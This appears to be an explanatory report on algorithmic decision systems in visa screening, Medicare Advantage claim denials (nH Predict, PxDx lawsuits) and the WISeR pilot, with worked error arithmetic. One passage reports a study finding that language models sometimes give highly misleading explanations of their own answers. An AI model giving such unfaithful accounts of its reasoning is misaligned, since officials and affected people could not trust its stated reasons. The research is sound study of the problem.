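# Algorithmic decisions in insurance, immigration and medicine, and the problem of using systems that are not fully understood

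## How a score becomes a decision, and what it means not to understand the system

An algorithmic decision system consists of software that makes, recommends or shapes decisions about people, and the procedure for using it. Health insurers use these systems to select claims to refuse and to judge requests for prior authorization, the approval a patient needs before the insurer will pay for a treatment. Immigration authorities use them to sort visa applications and to choose whom to investigate or detain. Hospitals use them to estimate which patients are about to get worse. The software ranges from a page of written rules to a large language model, which is trained on text and generates new text in answer to a prompt.

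Such software is now common, at least in hospitals. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) used survey answers from 2,203 hospitals to estimate that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 70% used it to predict how inpatients would fare. Yet often neither the person affected nor the official responsible can explain how a system works, why it produced a given result or how often it is wrong. Following a single case from the data to the appeal makes it easier to see where people stop understanding the system.

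### One application, step by step

In an invented case, Elena Marku, who is 26, applies for a visitor visa to spend three weeks with her sister. The authority handling her application uses a system to estimate how likely each applicant is to overstay.

The authority's programmers train the model on five years of old applications, matched to border records of who left. The border records are incomplete because some travellers drive out through crossings where nobody scans passports. The authority cares about people who stay on unlawfully, but it has no list of them, so the programmers train the model to predict which visas will have no recorded exit within 30 days of expiry. The recorded quantity that a model is trained to predict is called its target, and here the target includes people who went home on time by road. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making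 Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) treats such mismatches as failures of validity, a concept from the social sciences, and argues that flaws in how developers formulate the task can undermine the case for using a predictive tool at all.

The programmers choose a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weights. Every applicant starts at −5. Marku has never travelled abroad (+1.5), is under 30 (+1.0), and lives in a city with many recorded overstays (+1.1). The sum is −1.4, which the formula 1/(1 + e^1.4) turns into a probability of about 0.20, her score. Nobody entered her ethnicity, but if most people in her city belong to one minority, the city works as a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for another, in this case ethnicity.

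A score affects a case only once somebody attaches a consequence to it. The authority sends every file that scores above a threshold of 0.08 to an officer for close examination, and it approves most of the rest after a brief check. The threshold came from a staffing plan. The office can closely examine about 1,100 of every 10,000 files, and about that many score above 0.08.

The next step is human review, in which a person can accept or reject the system's output before it takes effect. The officer's screen shows the label "high risk" but not the score or the weights. He has ten minutes to review the file. He notices that Marku has a temporary job and modest savings, and he refuses the visa on the ground that he is not satisfied she would leave. Nothing in the file shows whether he would have refused it without the label.

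Marku appeals and encloses a new employment contract. A second officer rereads the papers, with the label still attached, and upholds the refusal. Neither Marku nor the second officer knows that her city raised the score, so neither of them questions whether it should have. Border records show only whether people who were let in went home, so the authority will never learn whether it was wrong to refuse her.

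Real systems leave out some of these steps or merge them. The British Home Office's former visa streaming tool sorted applications by risk before an officer decided them, while some insurers' software settles routine claims without meaningful human review. The sequence is still a useful checklist, because a fault at any step can produce a bad refusal even when every other step works as intended.

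### Counting the errors

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 200 of them, or 2%, would overstay. Suppose also that the authority knows who would overstay, although in practice it would not.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. If it is 80%, the system flags 160 of the 200 true cases and misses 40. Specificity is the share of everyone else that the system does not flag. If it is 90%, the system does not flag 8,820 of the other 9,800 people, but wrongly flags 980.

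| | Would overstay | Would leave on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The officer in Marku's case sees only the 1,140 files that the system flagged, not the other 8,860. What matters to him is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, which is 160 divided by 1,140, or 14%. About six of every seven people in his queue would have gone home on time, but an official who has heard only that the tool "catches 80% of overstayers" may well assume that a flagged applicant is probably an overstayer.

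The predictive value depends heavily on how common the true cases are. If the system screened a group in which 20% would overstay, with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 1,600 people correctly and 800 wrongly, and the predictive value would rise to 67%. So a figure from one consulate or hospital does not apply to another where true cases are more or less common.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. A stricter threshold might raise specificity to 98% and lower sensitivity to 50%. The authority would wrongly flag 196 people instead of 980, but it would miss 100 overstayers instead of 40. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a wrongful refusal does compared with an overstay, and modelling cannot settle that. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a system that flagged nobody would be right about 98% of applicants, compared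 with 89.8% for the original system.

### What can be read off each kind of model

The kinds of software in use differ in how much a competent person could learn by opening them up.

A reader can understand a system of written rules almost completely from the rules themselves. If a rule bars anyone with assets over a fixed sum, the reader can work out in advance how it will apply to any case, although the rule contains no evidence that the sum is sensible.

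A statistical model such as Marku's regression has a short list of weights, so a statistician can see how much each input adds to the score and recalculate any case by hand. Interpreting weights takes more care than interpreting rules. A weight of +1.1 for a city reflects a pattern in old data, but it does not show that living there makes anybody overstay. The weight may also change if the programmers add or drop another input that is correlated with the city.

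Deep networks, which are often used to read medical images, pass the inputs through many layers of arithmetic, with weights that can number in the millions. An engineer with full access can print every weight and still not understand how the model works, because no single weight corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise, such as the edge of a tumour. Developers therefore use indirect methods such as feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output for one case.

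Large language models are also deep networks, but much larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that general-purpose models have billions or trillions of parameters, and that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. It adds that the techniques for examining a model's inner workings rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead if used incorrectly. Unlike with other deep networks, a user can ask a language model for its reasons and get a fluent answer. That answer is more generated text, and testing is needed to determine whether it matches the process that produced the decision.

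*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 18 models. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then tried to predict its answer about a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The second prediction should be better if the explanation reflects the real criteria, and it was, by between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after seeing them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car drive on into four men, and its explanation cited a principle against taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, its answer was to swerve. A language model's stated reasons are therefore useful evidence about it, but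 an official could not safely record them as the reason a claim failed.

### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when someone who needs to know how it works or performs cannot find out. The sociologist Jenna Burrell's article "How the machine 'thinks'" (2016), the usual starting point on the subject, distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code or a table of weights. The third is technical complexity, since even specialists cannot follow the workings of a learned model at scale.

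Burrell separated these forms of opacity because they need different remedies, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. A court order can force the disclosure of a secret system without making it less complex. Training can help an officer who does not know what a log-odds weight is, but it cannot reveal a trade secret. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) proposes to address both lack of expertise and technical complexity by building systems that can explain themselves. It concedes that secrecy is harder to remedy, and that in some cases nobody wants to remedy it. A visa authority, for example, will argue that applicants would tailor their answers if they knew the weights.

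A fourth source is that nobody measured the results. Even if Marku's authority published its weights, trained its officers in statistics and used the simplest model on the market, it still would not know how many of the people it refuses would have gone home. That information does not exist, and someone would have to produce it, for example by admitting a random sample of flagged applicants and counting how many leave.

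Hospitals already face this problem. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, a retrospective study, describes limited evaluation of models on hospitals' own data as a notable gap. It warns that performance depends on the setting the training data came from and may worsen for particular patients. Most US hospitals that use predictive models report checking at least some of them for accuracy, so the gap is in how many models they check and how thoroughly. A single check also becomes outdated because of drift, the change in a model's performance after deployment as patients, records or practice change. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes a similar problem at the US Food and Drug Administration, where the volume of devices, more than 1,250, overwhelms the capacity for review.

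### Four questions an authority may be unable to answer

People who complain that nobody understands a system may be asking any of four questions, and answering one often doesn't help answer the others.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* distinguishes between explaining a mechanism (how the system computes its output) and explaining an instance (why it gave a particular result in a particular case). It notes that an explanation given before the decision can only concern the mechanism. Marku would have needed both a description of the inputs before she applied and an explanation afterwards that her city had counted against her.

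Finding out how often the system is wrong requires filling in the table of errors above with real outcomes, preferably broken down by group. Inspecting the weights cannot provide this information.

Even a full table of errors doesn't show what the system changes in practice. The tool may only add cost, because officers would have refused the same people anyway, or the label "high risk" may lead them to refuse people they would otherwise have admitted. The only way to find out is to compare decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it.

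Simple systems do not always do well on all four. Even when the rules are public and readable, an applicant can be refused without learning what to change. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, encoded the published rules for public housing in the United States, along with six other rule systems, and had language models write explanations of refusals. In one constructed case, a family has assets over the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which bars admission. The generated explanation correctly cites the assets and the relevant regulation, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home. In six of the seven rule systems, acting on any single true reason would not have reversed the decision in at least 95% of refusals with two or more separate grounds. This count covers every possible combination of facts, so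 it is not a rate among real applicants. The strongest commercial models cited enough grounds to make a reversal possible in 92% to 99% of the refusals tested, while some of the smaller models failed more often than they succeeded.

Sometimes the person affected cannot establish that a system was involved. Patients sued the American insurer Cigna over a program called PxDx. Cigna says the program uses no AI and resembles software that other insurers and the federal Medicare agency have used for years. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025) reports that a judge found three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing on some counts because they could not disprove Cigna's assertion that it had not used PxDx on their claims. Cigna says it notifies the doctor and patient whenever it uses the program. In a parallel suit over nH Predict, a tool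 that forecasts recovery times, neither side can point to a clear notice of that kind. Elizabeth Edwards, a lawyer at the National Health Law Program, told Bloomberg Government that much of the harm comes from "very simple algorithms or rules-based engines".

Breast screening in Sweden is nearly the opposite case. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with the support of a deep network. No radiologist can follow how the network gets from pixels to a score. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women. Readers with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard reading, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both arms. Readers with AI support recalled 2.2% of women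 for further tests, which implies that about 28% of the women they recalled had cancer.

Later analyses also counted the cancers that readers had missed, by following the women to see who developed cancer between screening rounds. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports 12% fewer of these interval cancers with AI support, a difference that was not significant. It also reports a significant 6.7% rise in sensitivity, with specificity at 98.5% in both arms. The screening programme therefore knows a good deal about how often the readings are wrong and, because the trial had a comparison group, what the software changed, but it could not tell a woman why the network scored her image as it did. Marku's visa authority could explain an applicant's score, because it is a simple sum using three weights, but it does not know how many of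 its refusals are mistakes.

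## Health insurance: predicted recovery times and automated claim refusals

A health insurer should find it easier than Marku's visa authority to learn that a refusal was wrong, because a refused patient can appeal and another doctor can read the medical record. Yet the best-known figure for an insurer's errors comes from a lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs put the error rate of a program called nH Predict at 90%. UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to manage nursing-home stays for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. The company had about 7.61 million Medicare Advantage members at the end of September 2026 and holds 30% of the market, according to Boursorama's *UnitedHealth intente un procès contre le gouvernement américain*.

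### How nH Predict fits into a nursing-home stay

Someone who has broken a hip often moves from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. Medicare pays only while the patient needs this daily care and cannot practically get it elsewhere, such as at home. UnitedHealth delegates this check to naviHealth, a contractor it began using in July 2019 and bought in 2020.

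nH Predict draws on a database of about six million patients, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of the industry. The program compares a new patient with that pool and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. A court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), lists its other outputs, which include how much function the patient may regain, the chance of a return to hospital, and where similar patients went when they left.

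Length of stay is an awkward target for prediction because it depended on how long somebody was willing to pay as well as on how fast the patient recovered. If insurers cut some past stays short, the program will predict short stays for similar patients, and each new stay that ends on the predicted day will seem to confirm the prediction. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened because UnitedHealth has not had to disclose the data.

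Suppose the program predicts 18 days for a woman with a broken hip. A care coordinator, typically a nurse or physical therapist, can use the estimate to arrange home care in good time, and also uses it to help choose when to review her case. On day 16, say, the coordinator collects the facility's notes and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. About 1,500 coordinators do this work. UnitedHealth says that they use their own clinical judgement to set the review dates, and that they may approve care but not deny it.

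The medical director, one of about 122 physicians at naviHealth, reads the woman's clinical information and decides whether she still meets Medicare's criteria. If the director decides she does not, she receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which gives the date when payment will stop. Medicare requires at least two days' notice. She can then go home, appeal, or stay and risk paying the bill herself.

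Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped paying, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

### Who decides that payment should stop

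UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead, and that members would not have paid the same premiums had they known.

UnitedHealth Group calls nH Predict a care support tool. The company says that only physicians make adverse decisions, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually without relying on the program. It also says that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, and that naviHealth does not use it for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals.

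The plaintiffs could be right that the program shortened stays even if UnitedHealth is right about who signed the denials. A physician could sign every denial while the program strongly influenced which patients a physician considered, and when. The woman with the broken hip can be denied more days only once her case comes up for review, and the prediction helps set that date. If the program had predicted 30 days, her coordinator might have reviewed her case two weeks later, when she would have been closer to going home anyway.

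Much then depends on how free the coordinators were to depart from the prediction. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to naviHealth's internal documents, the company set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One per cent of an 18-day stay is a little over four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. To meet it, a coordinator who lets one patient stay a week longer than predicted must offset that week with other patients who leave earlier than predicted. This gives coordinators a reason to refer a borderline case to a physician instead of approving it. The reported target is the strongest evidence for the plaintiffs, because UnitedHealth's description of the prediction as only a planning aid does not explain why staff would be disciplined for departing from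 it.

The evidence on denial rates is weaker. In its *Order* (2026) on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cites *Refusal of Recovery*, a Senate subcommittee's staff report from October 2024. As the court reads the report, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But UnitedHealth began using nH Predict at the same time as it took on naviHealth, a contractor with its own staff and procedures, so the increase cannot show how much either contributed. Post-acute care also includes care in rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth never used nH Predict.

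Comparing UnitedHealth with a second insurer might help to separate the effects of the program from those of management. naviHealth also served Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage insurer, which faces a class action on nearly identical facts, *Barrows v. Humana*, in a federal court in Kentucky. If Humana had the same predictions but gave its reviewers different targets, a court would learn more from comparing the two companies' denials than from UnitedHealth's increase alone.

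### What the plaintiffs may see

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on whether a patient was entitled to more care. He allowed two claims to proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law adds to contracts. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise about who would make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs could win even if no one establishes how often the denials were wrong.

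That narrowing shaped the discovery order of 9 March 2026. UnitedHealth had argued that documents from before July 2019 were irrelevant because it was not yet using the program. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed and ordered it to produce its policies on nursing-facility claims from January 2017 onward, so that the plaintiffs can see what changed. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The order also covers the records of the company's internal AI Review Board, the savings it expected when it bought naviHealth, and the performance reviews, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors.

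The court refused to order disclosure of the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the program because it did not consider them relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs' experts therefore cannot recalculate anyone's prediction or search the database for stays that insurers had cut short.

That is a sensible line to draw for the question in this lawsuit. Pay and discipline records can show what happened to a coordinator who allowed 25 days when the program predicted 18, while the code would show how the program reached 18. But the line leaves out much of the evidence about accuracy, though perhaps not all of it. UnitedHealth must hand over all documents "analyzing or discussing nH Predict", which would seem to include the results of any tests naviHealth ran to compare its predictions with what happened to patients.

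In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, the ruling that would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. She expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. One plaintiff, William Hull, has died, and in July 2026 *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) asked the court to replace him with the executors of his estate.

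In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs said UnitedHealth had asked too late, because it had known since 2023 that they were claiming overpaid premiums.

### Testing the "90% error rate"

The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

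If patients appeal 0.2% of 100,000 denials and 90% of those appeals succeed, 180 denials are reversed and 20 are upheld. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800. Based on these figures, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 180 (0.18%), if all the unreviewed denials were correct, to 99,980 (99.98%), if all of them were wrong.

Better data narrow the range less than one might hope. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a review by the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) summarises the results for June 2024, from 19 companies that cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. They denied 12% of requests, patients or their providers appealed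 18% of the denials, and the companies reversed 95% of those. For prior authorization of every kind in 2023, HEALTH CARE un-covered gives an appeal rate of about 12% and a reversal rate of more than 80%. The same arithmetic gives these limits, with 80% standing in for "more than 80%":

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Fewest that could be wrong | Most that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
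| UnitedHealth, as alleged in *Lokken* | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |
| Nursing-facility admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

At least one in six of the nursing-facility denials, or about 2% of all requests for admission, were reversed on review. AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general's conclusion that "some enrollees were initially denied medically necessary care". The figures do not support a more specific claim than "some".

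The alleged 0.2% also looks oddly low next to 12% and 18%. The newsletter describes it as a share of patients, so it may not be a share of denials.

Even the limits in the table depend on treating every reversal as the correction of a mistake and every denial upheld on appeal as correct. An insurer may reverse a denial because the appeal included records that the first reviewer never had, or because the claim is too small to be worth contesting. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases on average than those who do not, which would put the true share of mistaken denials below the reversal rate. But a frail patient with no family nearby may have an excellent case and never appeal, and appeals data do not show how many such patients there are.

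A court or regulator could estimate how often the denials were wrong by drawing 600 at random from the full list of notices, whether or not the patient appealed, and mixing in a random sample of 600 stays that naviHealth approved. Two independent physicians would read each patient's record as it stood on the day of the decision and apply Medicare's criteria, without seeing the prediction, the original decision or the result of any appeal. A third would decide where they disagreed. Six hundred denials are enough to estimate the share of wrong ones to within about four percentage points. Including approved stays would keep the reviewers from guessing the original decision, and would also show how often UnitedHealth paid for care that Medicare does not cover.

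That sample would measure the whole procedure, including the physician's part in it. To measure the effect of nH Predict alone, naviHealth would have to withhold the prediction from a random half of its coordinators and compare how long the two groups' patients stayed and how they fared afterwards.

The American Hospital Association reports from the inspector general's review that naviHealth handled half of all the admission requests and denied 14% of them. The denial rate was 11% where insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. The insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, interprets the 97% in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* as showing how often "their algorithm or AI tools get the decision wrong".

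It cannot show that, because it again counts only appeals. The admission requests also date from June 2024, and UnitedHealth says naviHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict for such requests in May 2023. If that is true, naviHealth denied more requests than other reviewers did even when it wasn't using the program, which suggests that switching the program off would not solve the problem.

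### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's much simpler system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), raises the same question about physicians. It compares the procedure code and the diagnosis code on a bill that a doctor has already sent in. Cigna's coverage policies list the diagnoses for which it considers each procedure necessary. If a policy covers a vitamin D test for patients with bone disease, a bill that pairs the test with a code for bone disease goes through, while one that pairs it with a code for tiredness goes to a medical director, who can approve the denial.

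Cigna's system makes no predictions, and anyone with the policies could work out how it will treat a claim. The dispute is over how much the medical director does. The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that the system lets doctors deny payment automatically "in batches of hundreds or thousands at a time". They rely on a March 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* repeats the investigation's main finding, that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

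In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admits using it to speed payment for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments and to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarises its case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they sign, and can work quickly because the policies already reflect the medical literature. It also says its letters give patients the specific reason for a denial and explain how to appeal.

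Part of this is persuasive. If the only question is whether a code appears on a list, a doctor has little to add, and more time would not change the answer. But a diagnosis code is only a proxy for medical need. The doctor's office may have entered the wrong code, or the patient may have a good reason for the test that the listed codes don't cover. Cigna says that its medical directors "can and would overturn initial claim denials" if an appeal showed that the service was necessary. So the system will sometimes refuse claims for necessary care, and Cigna relies on patients to notice and object, though many will presumably pay for a cheap blood test themselves instead.

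Whether PxDx counts as an algorithm matters little to those patients, but it is one in the ordinary sense of the word, because it compares two codes using a fixed rule.

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd narrowed the suit against Cigna by dismissing the claim for unpaid benefits. According to Cigna's summary, he found that the plaintiffs could not point to anything in their plans that required coverage or ruled out a system like PxDx. He let three of the six plaintiffs continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty under federal employee benefits law to act in members' interests. Two of those three could also continue with a claim under California's unfair competition law.

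The docket then lists an "order of dismissal" in August 2026. That *Minute Order* (2026) dismissed only one plaintiff, Abdulhussein Abbas, at the request of both sides. Their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) states that his dismissal does not affect the two remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, or the class they hope to represent. Dababneh is now the only plaintiff bringing the unfair competition claim.

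The case therefore continues on a larger scale. Hoff (2026) reports in the legal news service Law360 that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of 3 million people. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties agreed that Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs would reply by 15 March. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses are giving evidence jointly for this case and a parallel one in Connecticut, *Snyder v. Cigna*.

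Cigna's main argument against a class action is that each test has its own coverage policy, so the reasons for denial differ from claim to claim. The plaintiffs answer that Cigna put all the claims through the same process, and that they are suing over that process. If the judge agrees with Cigna, members would have to sue individually over tests that Cigna itself calls low-cost, and few would bother.

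### Rules on software in coverage decisions

American law regulates these systems mainly by requiring that a qualified person make the denial. The federal Medicare agency issued the main rule for Medicare Advantage in April 2023 and applied it to coverage from 2024. Plans must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the case before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary.

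In February 2024 the agency issued guidance applying this to software like nH Predict. Insurers may use a program to help predict how long a patient will stay, but they may not end coverage based on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. LeadingAge notes that the agency also holds insurers responsible for what their contractors do.

UnitedHealth's account of nH Predict fits these rules closely, and the company can also cite the 2023 rule, in which the agency calls such controls on care "an important means" of reducing inappropriate use. The rules directly cover the grounds for a denial, but they are much less applicable to a prediction that sets the date of a review, or to a manager who expects stays to match the prediction on average. Traditional Medicare, which has rarely required prior authorization, is testing its own paid AI reviewers in a pilot called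 WISeR.

California went further with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that a health plan uses to judge medical necessity, so a tool need not be an algorithm to be covered. Only a licensed physician or other competent professional, not the tool, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The tool must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. State regulators may inspect it, and the plan must periodically review its accuracy. The plaintiffs against Cigna rely on an older clause of the same California statute, which they read as already requiring physicians, not computers, to make these decisions. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025 that also restrict denials by software alone.

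These state laws do not protect many of the people in this section. The Medicare Act overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and the court in *Lokken* dismissed several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims on that ground, though not the two based on contract. SB 1120 would therefore probably not have helped a Californian in Gene Lokken's position. Under the federal law on employee benefits, state insurance rules also do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

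Where the laws apply, they rely heavily on the physician's review. But physicians may defer to a system that has already marked a claim for refusal, a tendency known as automation bias. Neither the federal rule nor SB 1120 sets a minimum review time, so an insurer could comply on paper with reviews that last a few seconds. SB 1120's requirement to review accuracy could expose this, but only if insurers check denials that nobody appealed, which the law does not require.

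## Medicare's pilot of paid AI reviewers

The denials in *Lokken* and the Cigna suit came from private insurers. Since January 2026, the WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot has brought AI reviewers into traditional Medicare, the government's own program. Companies use AI to judge whether patients need certain treatments, and Medicare pays them a share of what their refusals save. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicare, plans to run the pilot through 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with a different company reviewing requests in each state.

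### From request to refusal

The 13 services on the first year's list include epidural steroid injections for pain, fusion of bones in the neck, implanted nerve stimulators, incontinence devices, and skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that will not heal. CMS left out emergency care and services whose delay would put patients at substantial risk.

Suppose a surgeon in Ohio wants to implant a nerve stimulator in a patient with chronic pain. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), Innovaccer, the review company for Ohio, reviews the case either before or after the operation. If she sends the records beforehand, Innovaccer should answer within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient. If she operates first and sends the bill, Medicare's regular claims contractor holds it while Innovaccer asks for the records and decides whether Medicare should pay.

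The reviewing company compares the records with Medicare's coverage criteria, which the pilot does not change. CMS requires only that the company use "enhanced technology". Most public descriptions of the software come from the companies that sell it. According to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*, Genzeon, which reviews requests in New Jersey, says its AI summarises clinical records, compares them with guidelines and sorts requests by complexity. Cohere Health, the reviewer for Texas, says its platform can automate up to 90% of requests.

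The software may approve a request without human review, and CMS says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that it wants automatic approvals wherever possible. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.

If Innovaccer refuses the stimulator, it must send the surgeon a detailed explanation. She can resubmit the request as often as she likes, and each time she can ask to discuss it with one of Innovaccer's clinicians. But she cannot appeal the refusal. To reach Medicare's appeals system, she would have to warn the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay, implant the device, send the bill and wait for Medicare to deny it. An encounter of this kind cost Medicare $17,200 on average in 2024, so few patients are likely to take the risk.

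### The case for the pilot

CMS cites an estimate that wasteful care makes up 25% of US health spending. It also argues that some of the listed procedures expose patients to pain, bleeding and infection for no benefit, and that some providers bill for them anyway.

Skin substitutes are its best example. The health policy research group KFF calculates in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) that traditional Medicare spent $10.3 billion on them in 2024, more than 20 times as much as in 2019. That was 83% of the $12.3 billion it spent on all the listed services. Those services made up 5.3% of spending under Part B, which covers doctors and outpatient care.

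Most of that growth came from prices, which prior authorization does not control. The average price per service rose from $2,300 to $21,200. CMS has separately fixed a nationwide rate of about $127 per square centimetre, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects this to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%. Spending on everything else on the list rose by only 6.6% in five years, less than Part B spending as a whole.

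KFF expects the pilot to have a modest effect in its first year. About 207,500 people in the six states received a listed service in 2024. Nationally, 86% of patients who received these services were treated for orthopaedic pain and 9% received skin substitutes. Most people waiting for a decision are therefore in pain, although the spending that best justifies the pilot was on wound products.

### What a refusal is worth to the company

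For each refusal that stands, CMS pays the company

payment = B × (1 − d) × 25% × q

where B is a regional benchmark, the amount Medicare typically pays for the treatment and other items billed with it. The discount d is the share of claims for that treatment that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier q is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score for matters such as speed and accuracy.

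If the benchmark for a stimulator is $16,000 and the discount is 5%, the company earns $3,800 for a refusal with a good quality score, $3,610 with a middling one and $3,420 with a poor one. It earns nothing for an approval, or for a refusal if the same provider resubmits within 120 days and wins approval. CMS takes the money back if an appeal succeeds.

The value of a wrong refusal therefore depends on how likely somebody is to contest it. If a contest succeeds 90% of the time, a company with a good quality score can expect these amounts:

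| Chance that somebody contests the refusal | Chance of reversal | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $3,800 |
| 12% | 10.8% | $3,390 |
| 50% | 45% | $2,090 |
| 90% | 81% | $722 |

The 12% appeal rate is for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage in 2023. Doctors may contest WISeR refusals more often, because resubmitting is free and they don't have to operate first.

CMS points out that companies must pay for reviewing every resubmission themselves, which deters them from refusing cheap treatments. With a benchmark of $300 and the same discount, a company would earn about $71 from a refusal, and a second review by a doctor could easily cost that much. The deterrent is much weaker for a stimulator.

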